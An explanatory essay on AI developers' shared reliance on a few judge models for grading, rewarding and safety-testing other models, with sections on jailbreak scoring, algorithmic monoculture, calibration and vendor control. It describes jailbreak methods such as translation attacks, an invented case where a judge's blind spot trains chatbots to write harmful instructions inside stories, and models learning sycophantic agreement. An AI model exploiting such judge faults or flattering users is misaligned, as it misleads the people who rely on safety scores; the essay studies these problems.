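# Shared dependence on a few judge models in AI safety training and evaluation

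## How one model comes to grade, reward and train others

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers use the strongest of these models to build and test the others. A team that wants to know whether its new chatbot refuses dangerous requests rarely has time to read ten thousand answers, but it can use a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or one it has downloaded, to grade them. Developers also use these outside models to choose which answers a new model should learn from, and to write many of those answers. Because many groups rely on the same few models, results that look independent may depend on one model's judgments. Researchers disagree about how dangerous that is.

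A model can play three roles in another model's development. As a judge model, or judge, it scores, ranks or labels the other model's output. As a reward source, it supplies the score that the other model is trained to raise. (A reward source can also be a short program, such as one that checks a sum.) As a data generator, it writes training examples for the other model. One model can play all three roles, and a judge can easily become a reward source because its labels only need to be added to the training data.

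*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the judge's task as R = J(C1, …, Cn), where J is the judge, C1 to Cn are the candidate answers, and R is the result, which may be a score for each answer, a ranking, or a choice of the best. The judge sees a single answer when n = 1 and compares a pair when n = 2. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds context to the definition, meaning the instructions and examples supplied with the answer. Small changes to those instructions can change the verdict. Strictly, then, a judge is a model plus a prompt, and two groups that rent the same model share only part of their judge.

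### One pipeline, from prompt to safety test

After its first training, on a large body of text, a language model can continue a document but is not much use for answering questions. Developers fix this in a series of later steps called post-training. Large companies publish little about these steps, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models. The account below therefore follows *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The outside models used in that work are old by now, but outside models are still used at the same steps.

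1. Prompts. The team collects questions and requests, including harmful ones. The larger reasoning version of Olmo 3 ("Think") had about 86,000 safety prompts from three existing collections. An outside model can write or edit prompts too: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote some of the chat prompts for clarity.
2. Example answers. The new model first learns by imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, wrote the answers and the reasoning for those safety prompts. For the chat version ("Instruct"), GPT-4.1 wrote replacements for answers that older OpenAI models had supplied.
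3. Candidate answers. For the next stage the team needs two or more answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. These can come from the new model or from a pool of others.
4. Preference labels or rubric scores. Somebody or something has to say which answer is better. The Instruct version trained on about 260,000 pairs. Roughly half needed no judge, because the team simply counted a large model's answer as better than a tiny model's. For another 125,000, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from a pool of 23 open models. Other teams give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and add up the points.
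5. Reward. Some teams train a separate reward model to predict the labels. Others, Olmo's included, use a method called direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. After that comes reinforcement learning, where the model writes fresh answers and a reward source scores each one. Fixed rules scored Olmo's mathematics and test programs scored its code. For open-ended chat a judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, returned a number between 0 and 1.
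6. Training update. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A judge that is equally harsh on every answer therefore does no harm at this step, because the harshness cancels. A judge that puts the answers in the wrong order does.
7. Final safety test. The finished model answers a fixed set of harmful prompts, and a judge decides which answers are safe. Li and colleagues describe two common kinds of judge for this: a general model with a written policy in its prompt, and a small model specially trained on safety examples.

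GPT-4.1 thus wrote examples for Olmo 3 Instruct and later judged its preference pairs, two roles in one pipeline.

The preference stage seems to affect safety behaviour considerably, though the direction of the change depends on the measure. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a bias towards harmless options through the saved stages of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias is flat through imitation training and jumps at the preference stage. The Think version goes through the same stages but never develops the bias; its preference pairs contrast good reasoning with bad reasoning, while the Instruct pairs compare chat replies. On the safety tests of Ettinger and colleagues, however, the Instruct model's score fell slightly at the preference stage, from 92.1 to 88.9. We also can't infer from the jump what GPT-4.1 contributed, because it did not judge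 half of the pairs.

One experiment separates the two halves, but on a different behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* measures how often the smaller Olmo 3 agrees with users just to please them. The rate more than doubled after the preference stage. Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the large-versus-tiny pairs alone. The judge was the better source here, so whether dropping outside judges would help depends on what replaces them.

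A team can train its own judge, but that judge can still depend on whatever generated its training data. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a 2026 paper, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to judge safety and quality by rewarding it whenever its verdict matched a label. Those labels came from synthetic data.

### Why people stopped writing most of the labels

The labels in step 4 used to come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid workers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains against that reward model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Claude's developer Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but took all harmlessness labels from a model.

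Bai and colleagues' method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a hostile prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. A fresh copy of the model is then trained on the rewrites. In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge, which they call the feedback model, receives both answers, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the combined data and used its scores to train the chatbot.

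Crowdworkers found the resulting model more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. They had been told to mark down evasive answers, which counted against the older models. Bai and colleagues mainly wanted supervision that could keep up with models as capable as people or more so, a chatbot that explained its refusals, and training goals that anyone could read, rather than to save money. They also wanted to be able to change those goals without collecting new labels. They acknowledged that the approach automates decisions further and may obscure them. Over-trained models also tended to tell people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic still uses a constitution to generate synthetic data and rank responses, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026).

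Anthropic used its own model as the judge. Most groups have no such model, so they needed to know whether they could trust someone else's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), did the most to reassure them. The researchers wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compared the answers too. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

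The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people excludes ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the two answers. Of 1,343 first-turn comparisons of GPT-4's verdict with a person's, 859 remain without ties. With ties included, agreement drops to 66%, compared with 63% between two people and 33% for guessing.

| First-turn agreement on MT-Bench | Ties left out | Ties included |
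|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from around 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was plainly better. On either count, GPT-4 did about as well as a second graduate student, which was an achievement in 2023.

None of MT-Bench's eight question categories, which range from writing and roleplay to mathematics and the humanities, concerns harm. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, acknowledge that their study "largely neglects safety" but predict that similar methods could cover it with a changed prompt. Model judges also did worse on harder general tasks. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o with a widely used judging prompt scored 56.57% on difficult pairs of responses, where random guessing would score about 50%. Today's models are much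 stronger, so these results don't describe current judges, but the justification for using models as judges came largely from tests of helpfulness.

AI labels are also much cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) puts an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. The gap has since widened. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest edition November 2026) puts a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and one from a strong model at less than a cent. At those rates, labeling Olmo's 125,000 judged pairs would cost at least $125,000 with people and under $1,250 with a model. Very few university groups have $125,000 to spend on labels.

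Human and AI labels also differ in their errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more human labels reduces the effect of noise, because different workers make different mistakes. A single judge's bias enters every label of the kind it affects, so buying more labels from that judge only repeats it. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares only its main title with Lambert's book, switching to AI labels replaces P_human(y1 ≻ y2 | x), the probability that a person prefers answer y1 to y2 for prompt x, with P_AI(y1 ≻ y2 | x), so the new model learns from the AI's preferences wherever the two probabilities differ.

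Lambert also explains why teams rely on so few judges. Developers already train the leading models extensively to judge, so most teams don't need to build their own judges, and published training recipes seldom use the purpose-built ones that researchers have released. Companies that can afford human labels still use them and treat them as a competitive advantage.

### Hosted models, snapshots and open weights

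A proprietary model runs on its maker's computers. Outsiders can send it text and receive its replies, but they have no access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The maker usually sells access under two kinds of name. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever snapshot the maker has currently chosen. *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists such pairings, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded that gpt-5.6 points to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. If a paper names only the alias, readers have to guess which model the team used as a judge. Makers also retire snapshots. *Clarification needed*, another thread on the forum, quotes a notice that OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 10 December 2026.

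Anyone can download an open-weight model, store it and run the same judge again years later. Qwen3 32B, which scored Olmo's chat answers, is open-weight, and the Olmo team ran it on its own machines. The Allen Institute calls Olmo 3 "fully open", and the preference data is public, but GPT-4.1, which judged half of that data, is an OpenAI model whose weights are not public.

### An invented case: one judge in three places

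Suppose two unconnected groups use the same hosted model, J. Lab A has J pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trains a chatbot on those choices. University B trains a different chatbot by reinforcement learning, using J's score as the reward. Both groups report their chatbot's share of safe answers on the same benchmark of 1,000 harmful prompts, which also uses J to judge the answers.

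J's one fault is that it rates dangerous instructions as harmless if they appear inside a short story. Fifty of the benchmark's prompts ask for a story.

At lab A, some pairs contain a refusal and a story that includes working instructions. J rates both answers as safe and picks the story because it rates it as more helpful. At university B, the chatbot writes eight answers to such a prompt, six refusals and two stories. J gives each refusal 0.4 and each story 0.9, so the average is 0.525. Each story therefore has an advantage of +0.375 and each refusal −0.125, and the update makes stories more likely. Suppose that after training, both chatbots write the harmful story for all fifty prompts, and each also gives ten openly harmful answers to other prompts. J catches those ten but misses the fifty stories, so both groups publish a score of 99.0% when the true figure is 94.0%.

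The behaviour of chatbots A and B on story prompts has changed, together with their two published scores. A reader sees two teams reach the same reassuring number with different training methods, and takes each team's result as support for the other's. The chatbots' behaviour on the other 950 prompts has not changed, and neither has anything that a fixed rule or a person scored.

If people had labelled lab A's pairs and preferred the refusals, chatbot A would refuse all fifty stories and its 99.0% would be accurate. The benchmark would still show a tie with B, so lab A would get no credit for the better model. If A and B kept their training but a second judge, K, graded the benchmark, both scores would fall to 94.0%, provided K did not share J's fault. If J's maker repaired the fault without announcing it, both scores would fall by five points on the next run of the benchmark, even though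 neither chatbot had changed.

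## The main views on sharing judges

Researchers disagree about whether the two groups in the invented case would have done better to use separate judges, partly because they worry about different things. Some want everyone to use one good judge, since scores from different judges are hard to compare. Others fear that a shared judge's mistakes will affect everyone's results. People with a background in measurement tend to see a judge as an instrument whose errors they can estimate and subtract. Some researchers worry less about errors than about ownership, because a supplier can change or withdraw a model that other people's results depend on. Many of the researchers below hold several of these views.

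### One good judge for everyone

The case for a common judge arose because safety researchers measured the success of jailbreaks inconsistently. A jailbreak is a way of rewording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. Researchers who invent one report its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it works. By 2024, nearly every group had its own criteria for what counted as working.

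*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, and those papers rarely compared the same attacks. Many groups scored answers with a program that looked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Under that scoring, changing the maximum answer length could change the success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* called comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless".

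HarmBench fixed the answer length, the list of 510 harmful behaviours and the judge. For everything except copyright, the judge was a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B that the researchers had trained for the job. They also tested it and other judges on three kinds of answer that are hard to judge: a refusal that turns into compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and a harmful answer to a different request. Many of the judges then in use did badly. The fixed setup let the researchers compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. They found that no attack beat every model and no model resisted every attack.

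Loose scoring had misled people about how well jailbreaks worked. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. The paper that made the claim had printed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full answers they got contained nothing anyone could use.

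StrongREJECT compared six older scoring methods with the median human rating, using 1,361 answers to jailbroken requests that five paid people rated on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. Five of the six methods overstated the harm. Searching for refusal phrases was the worst method. Its scores were 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who relied on it would tend to prefer the weaker attacks. The HarmBench judge and StrongREJECT's own judge both scored only about 0.01 too high.

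StrongREJECT's judge works from a rubric:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are the judge's ratings of the answer, rescaled from 0 to 1. A rambling answer therefore scores as low as a refusal. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Souly and colleagues could score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their prompts in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

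A common judge can be cheap and accurate, but the strongest argument for it is that it makes scores comparable. A judge that scores every model three points too high still ranks them correctly, while the ranking may be wrong if different models are scored by judges with different leniency. This only works if the common judge is evenly lenient, and judge J was lenient only about stories.

The field never fully adopted a common standard. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardise important parts of safety testing, but organisations still use different judges, attempt limits and reporting habits. An attack's measured success can still depend heavily on how it is scored. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks in three ways. Translation into rarely used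 languages such as Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% when scored by a specially trained judge, and 2.7% when scored by Alibaba's Qwen3 30B with the StrongREJECT rubric. It ranked first among the eight attacks on two of these measures and last on the other.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. But they read one model's 50 final answers to the translation attack, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

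Even supporters of a standard judge don't want it used for everything. Mazeika and colleagues criticise several earlier papers for scoring attacks with the same measure they had optimised the attacks against, and recommend a separate judge for the final score. By that rule, university B was wrong to use J as both reward source and final judge, even if J was the best judge available.

### A common point of failure

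Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if the farmer plants a single variety of crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even if the shared algorithm never suffers a comparable failure, and even if it is more accurate than any alternative.

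In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

The disadvantage of sharing an algorithm falls on whichever firm hires second, because it gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm uses its own recruiter instead, it gets an independent opinion about who is best. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice is worth more on average than its second, so the independent opinion is worth having. They also assume that the second firm does better when the first firm chose less accurately,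 since better candidates are left.

In the proof, let U_A be the expected value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm, and U_H the expected value when it uses a human recruiter. Let U_AH be the value of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used a human, with U_AA, U_HA and U_HH defined the same way.

1. Choose the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two methods: U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.
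2. The left-hand side is also the total value of both hires when both firms use the algorithm.
3. If both used recruiters, the total would be U_H + U_HH.
4. That is larger, because U_HH is greater than U_AH by the second assumption.

If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, but both would still be better off if they both used recruiters.

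The theorem doesn't carry over directly to judges. Its proof relies on firms competing for scarce candidates, whereas lab A's judge and university B's judge can both pick the same answer. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that sharing a judge makes AI less safe. The simpler idea behind it, that two independent opinions contain more information than one opinion repeated, still applies to judges.

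That idea underlies worries about AI oversight, the use of models to supervise other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues warn of shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also looks at how often models are wrong together.

Using a judge from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared failures. Under the "component sharing hypothesis", which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces to Bommasani and colleagues (2022), systems built on the same base model or the same data tend to fail the same people. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies a similar argument to teams of AI agents. Copies of one model can all fail on the same input, so a backup copy gives less protection than it seems to. Models from different companies also share much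 of their training text and many training methods.

A shared bias is also hard to detect by comparing judges with each other. The usual precautions are to use several judges and report how well they agree, but a shared bias also makes judges agree. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example from personality-style questionnaires rather than safety. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. Someone who saw only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate.

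Some of the best objections come from Raghavan himself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They write mostly about hiring, but three of their points apply to judges:

- The alternatives aren't independent either. Human recruiters share prejudices, for instance against foreign accents, and separately built algorithms learn from overlapping data. Replacing one judge with many therefore gains less than the theory promises.
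- One algorithm can combine many. In their simulations, a single ranking made by averaging every firm's estimates produced the best hires, separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking came last.
- It may be easier to find and fix a fault in one algorithm that everybody uses than in a tangle of different ones.

They accept that using a variety of algorithms is preferable if the shared one is no better than any of the alternatives, and they aren't sure that combining many algorithms is practical.

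*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, in a more general version of the hiring model, firms that each choose what is best for themselves still get at least half of the best possible total value. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg proved the 2021 theorem.) The result holds only if, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far rankings can violate this condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

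Judge J breaks the rule on story prompts, where it always prefers the dangerous answer. If Lambert is right that AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias, the reassuring result covers noise, which matters less here than bias.

Researchers also dispute how much monoculture exists. Two models may fail on the same questions just because the questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that estimates of excess agreement could fall almost to zero once they accounted for question difficulty. They don't conclude that the problem is imaginary, because if all the models in a sample are alike, the questions they all get wrong will look hard, whatever caused the errors.

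### An instrument with errors to correct

One view is that whether anyone has checked a judge against trusted labels matters much more than how many groups use it. On this view, a judge with a known bias is still useful because its users can correct for it, just as someone can correct for a bathroom scale they know reads two kilograms too heavy.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge's errors with two numbers. Let q1 be the probability that it passes a good answer and q0 the probability that it fails a bad one. If the true share of good answers is θ, the share that the judge passes will on average be

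p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

People label a sample of answers to estimate q0 and q1. In the invented case, each chatbot gave 940 safe answers and 60 harmful ones. J passed all the safe answers, so q1 is 1, and caught 10 of the harmful ones, so q0 is 1/6. Correcting the published score of 0.99 gives (0.99 + 1/6 − 1) / (1/6) = 0.94, the true share of safe answers. This correction doesn't require knowing that stories caused J's errors.

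The strongest version of the argument is that a judge doesn't have to be unbiased. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small labelled sample to correct the judge's scores on a large one. The labelled sample must be random, and the human labels must be good. In the worked example, a student tests a new feature, and the judge's scores show no measurable effect. The student then labels 15 outputs from each version, and the correction shows that the feature helps, an improvement the judge's length bias had hidden.

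Fifteen labels can be enough to correct a bias that affects most answers, such as a preference for length, but safety failures are often rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful stories, a random sample of 15 will contain none of them about 46% of the time, and the correction will then do nothing about them. With 100 labels the chance falls below 1%, but the sample would still usually miss a fault that affects one answer in 1,000. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes another calibration method, similarly warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data and inherits any flaws in the human labels.

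Another approach is to test judges deliberately for faults. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built software that rewrites answers and checks whether the judge responds correctly. Some rewrites should change the verdict, such as turning an acceptable answer into one that breaks the rules. Others shouldn't, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or padding the answer. They tested four judges on four benchmarks, three of them about safety or misuse, and none was reliable throughout. Each benchmark had only ten to sixteen original items, too few to show much about which judge is best, but the results do show that formatting alone can change a verdict.

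Calibration, even when perfect, also can't make attack success rates comparable if they measure different things. It can only fix poor measurements. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from these rates have one of these two problems.

For anyone worried about training, a bigger limitation is that these corrections apply to averages. They would correct lab A's published score but would not undo what its chatbot has already learned from J's individual choices.

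### The problem of control

A calibration holds for one version of one judge, and the people who calibrated it usually don't decide how long that version exists. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, audited 74,029 papers on language technology and concluded that the field's experiments run "on instruments that the field does not control". A supplier can update a model without notice, retire it or change its price. Dong and colleagues consider commercial models legitimate and often necessary, but they want every paper to report the exact version, how the researchers accessed it, whether it is due for retirement, what it cost, and how others could repeat the work once it is gone.

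Access to a hosted model can end quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports tests run on hosted models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available from the host.

The longest-running example, Perspective API, is older than today's judge models. This free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has scored the "toxicity" of text since 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter toxic text out of a model's training data in 29 of them and to evaluate models in 61. Jigsaw retrained it without keeping old versions available, so scores from different years weren't comparable.

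Using one tool at several stages also meant that a later stage could reward errors made at an earlier one. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. A filter with that fault removes such sentences from the training data, so the new model writes fewer of them, and Perspective then rates the model as less toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a research field should build and govern its own measuring tools. Lambert reached a similar conclusion about models in general in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, written in June 2026. Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's help with some AI research without telling the affected users, a practice it soon changed.

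Perspective was often the best tool available, which is awkward for this view. Hartmann and colleagues report that it did very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world tests, and that the academic models did worse. They blame the low value that researchers place on building infrastructure, not a lack of technical ability. That may be right, but owning a judge won't give the field a better one if researchers won't do the work of building it.

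### Where the views are compatible, and what would decide between them

Wanting a common judge is compatible with wanting control over it. Mazeika and colleagues released their judge for anyone to download because closed models "can change under the hood without warning". Souly and colleagues released a rubric for use with a hosted model, and also released a small open-weight judge that they trained on about 15,000 answers labelled with that rubric. Users of the small judge can keep using it when a supplier retires a hosted model, though it has presumably picked up some tendencies of the hosted model that labelled its training data.

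A common judge also suits calibration, since one large set of human labels can then serve everybody.

Fears of monoculture and of losing control are easy to confuse because both lead to complaints about depending on OpenAI, but they call for different remedies. If the whole field moved to one open-weight judge, nobody could take it away, but everyone would share its blind spots. Each group could instead use hosted judges from three companies, which might have different blind spots, but any of the companies could withdraw its judge at short notice.

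The four views largely agree on how many groups use the same judges but disagree on whether that is welcome. Their direct conflicts are over the factual questions in the table, where they lead to different expectations. Few of these researchers have made explicit predictions, so the entries are inferred from their arguments. An anchor set is a fixed set of items with trusted labels that a group rescores periodically to check whether its judge has changed.

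| Question | One common judge | Common point of failure | Calibration | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do different models make the same mistakes? | Sometimes, but the best judge makes the fewest | Yes, more often than their accuracy explains | Perhaps, but good human labels will reveal them | Perhaps, but changing suppliers is still a risk |
| Do panels or statistical corrections help? | Only slightly, compared with the best single judge | Panels help only if the members differ, and small samples miss rare faults | Correction works even with one biased judge | Only until a supplier changes or retires a judge |
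| Do judges favour their own output? | Too little to upset most rankings | Yes, and they favour similar models too | Yes, by an amount that people can measure and subtract | Yes, and outsiders can't trace the cause in a closed model |
| Do a judge's faults pass to the models it trains? | Some do, but the benefit of good labels is larger | Yes, so unrelated models acquire the same faults | Yes, unless people check the labels before training | Yes, along with choices that the supplier never explained |
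| What happens when a judge changes version? | Accuracy improves and most rankings survive | Many groups' results move together | An anchor set shows the change, and new labels correct for it | Nobody can check the old results once the old version is gone |
| Do limits on access hold up research? | Rarely, because another good judge is available | Many groups are stuck at once, and substitutes may share the old faults | Briefly, until people have calibrated a replacement | Yes, unless researchers hold the weights |

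How much sharing judges matters depends mostly on whether judges from different companies make the same mistakes on safety. If their mistakes are largely separate, a group can protect itself cheaply by adding a second judge, and the argument about monoculture is much weaker. But adding a second judge won't reveal rare mistakes that both judges make, and neither will collecting a few dozen human labels.

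## How many groups rely on the same judges

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI safety researchers use each model as a judge. The closest evidence comes from literature reviews in neighbouring fields, the methods sections of individual safety papers, and a few disclosures by AI companies. It suggests that research groups depend heavily on a few companies, especially OpenAI, but use many of those companies' models.

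### Counts from neighbouring fields

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reports "widespread reliance on a single judge model per study" among 33 papers from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language technology. Doğruöz and colleagues first found 650 papers whose title or abstract mentioned both language models and judging. They were interested in languages other than English, and adding terms such as "multilingual" to the search cut the 650 to 49. They analysed the 33 in which a model assessed text that another model or a person had written.

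GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers, and ten of those used no other judge. Thirteen papers used only proprietary judges and three used only open-weight ones. Papers with an open-weight judge usually had a GPT judge too, including ten of the 13 that used Llama and five of the seven that used Qwen. Fifteen papers (45%) kept to a single model family, so "widespread" may be a little strong for the reliance on one judge. But only one paper combined several judges' verdicts into a single label.

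Four of the 33 papers concerned safety or toxicity. Three of them used JudgeLM, a judge built on the open-weight model Vicuna, without comparing its verdicts with human or reference labels. The fourth used GPT and Claude models alongside specialist safety judges, and checked their verdicts. Four papers are too few to generalise from, but they show that groups can come to rely on the same open-weight judge, as well as on the same proprietary one.

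Groups that use the same judge often rely on the same evidence that it is reliable. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a team that translated the MT-Bench questions into Arabic and kept the same judge, but relied on the English results as evidence of its reliability. Another team used GPT-4o as its only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on GPT-4o's language coverage instead of checking any Nepali verdicts.

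Two larger counts come from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 134 studies, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49.

| Field | Studies | With an OpenAI judge | With only OpenAI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual language technology | 33 | 26 (79%) | 10 (30%) |
| Healthcare, smaller review | 49 | 36 (73%) | 27 (55%) |
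| Healthcare, larger review | 134 | 90 (67%) | – |

In both healthcare reviews, OpenAI is by far the most common supplier of judge models. In the larger review, Google is second with 35 studies and Anthropic third with 27. More than half of the studies in the smaller review used only GPT judges, while most of those in the larger one used judges from more than one model family. The reviews covered different sets of studies, so this difference may come from their search methods.

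The 134 healthcare studies share a judge supplier far more often than they share a judge model. If you pick two of them at random, the chance that both used an OpenAI judge is about 45%. The chance that both used GPT-4o, the most common single model, is only about 6%, because it appears in 34 studies. The 45% figure is the relevant one for concerns about control, since OpenAI's decisions about price and access can affect every study with an OpenAI judge. For concerns about shared mistakes, the relevant figure depends on how often GPT-4o errs on the same items as OpenAI's other models. If they err together, 45% is the closer figure.

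The use of model judges has grown quickly, at least for some tasks. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) used three open-weight models to extract information from 14,171 papers published at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. By 2025, more than 40% of papers on dialogue generation used a model judge. In machine translation, only 31 papers did so over the whole period. Dialogue researchers tended to use model judges to assess helpfulness and harmlessness, and people to assess appropriateness and naturalness.

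*Order in the Evaluation Court* also reports how often papers check model judges against human evaluators. Of the 433 papers that used both, 254 compared the two, and the other 41% did not report whether the verdicts matched. The abstract's figure of under 8% for explicit comparison is a share of all 3,334 papers in the final analysis, including those that never used a model judge.

### What papers disclose

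An accurate count of judges depends on papers reporting which models they used. In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, de Wynter (2024) examined 2,054 research papers about language models that cited the papers introducing GPT-3 or GPT-4. Of those that claimed state-of-the-art results and for which model versions were relevant, 73% stated which versions they used.

The 73% figure is about the models that a paper tested, and a paper can describe those precisely but its judge vaguely. The labels came from a May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. De Wynter checked 100 papers by hand and found 82% of its labels for this question correct. If its error rate was the same in both directions, the correction formula for a judge's known error rates would raise 73% to about 86%. De Wynter noticed that GPT-4o tended to overlook relevant text, which also suggests an undercount.

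So most papers in the audit probably did name versions, and reporting may be less of a problem than critics fear. However, papers that used model judges reported less about their methods than average, and they became more common over time. Very few papers claimed state-of-the-art results based only on a model judge, at least up to June 2024, when the audit's data ends.

### Judges in safety benchmarks and audits

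Some safety benchmarks come with a judge model. HarmBench, for example, includes one that anyone can download. Auditing tools often let the user choose the judge, in which case readers can infer little about which model was used from the tool's name.

Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, is the clearest example. It uses three models. The target is the model under test. An auditor invents a situation and plays the user and the surroundings, including any software tools. A judge then reads the conversation and scores how strongly the target showed a behaviour, such as flattery. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls Petri a leading tool in automated evaluation and lists several studies that used it, including an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

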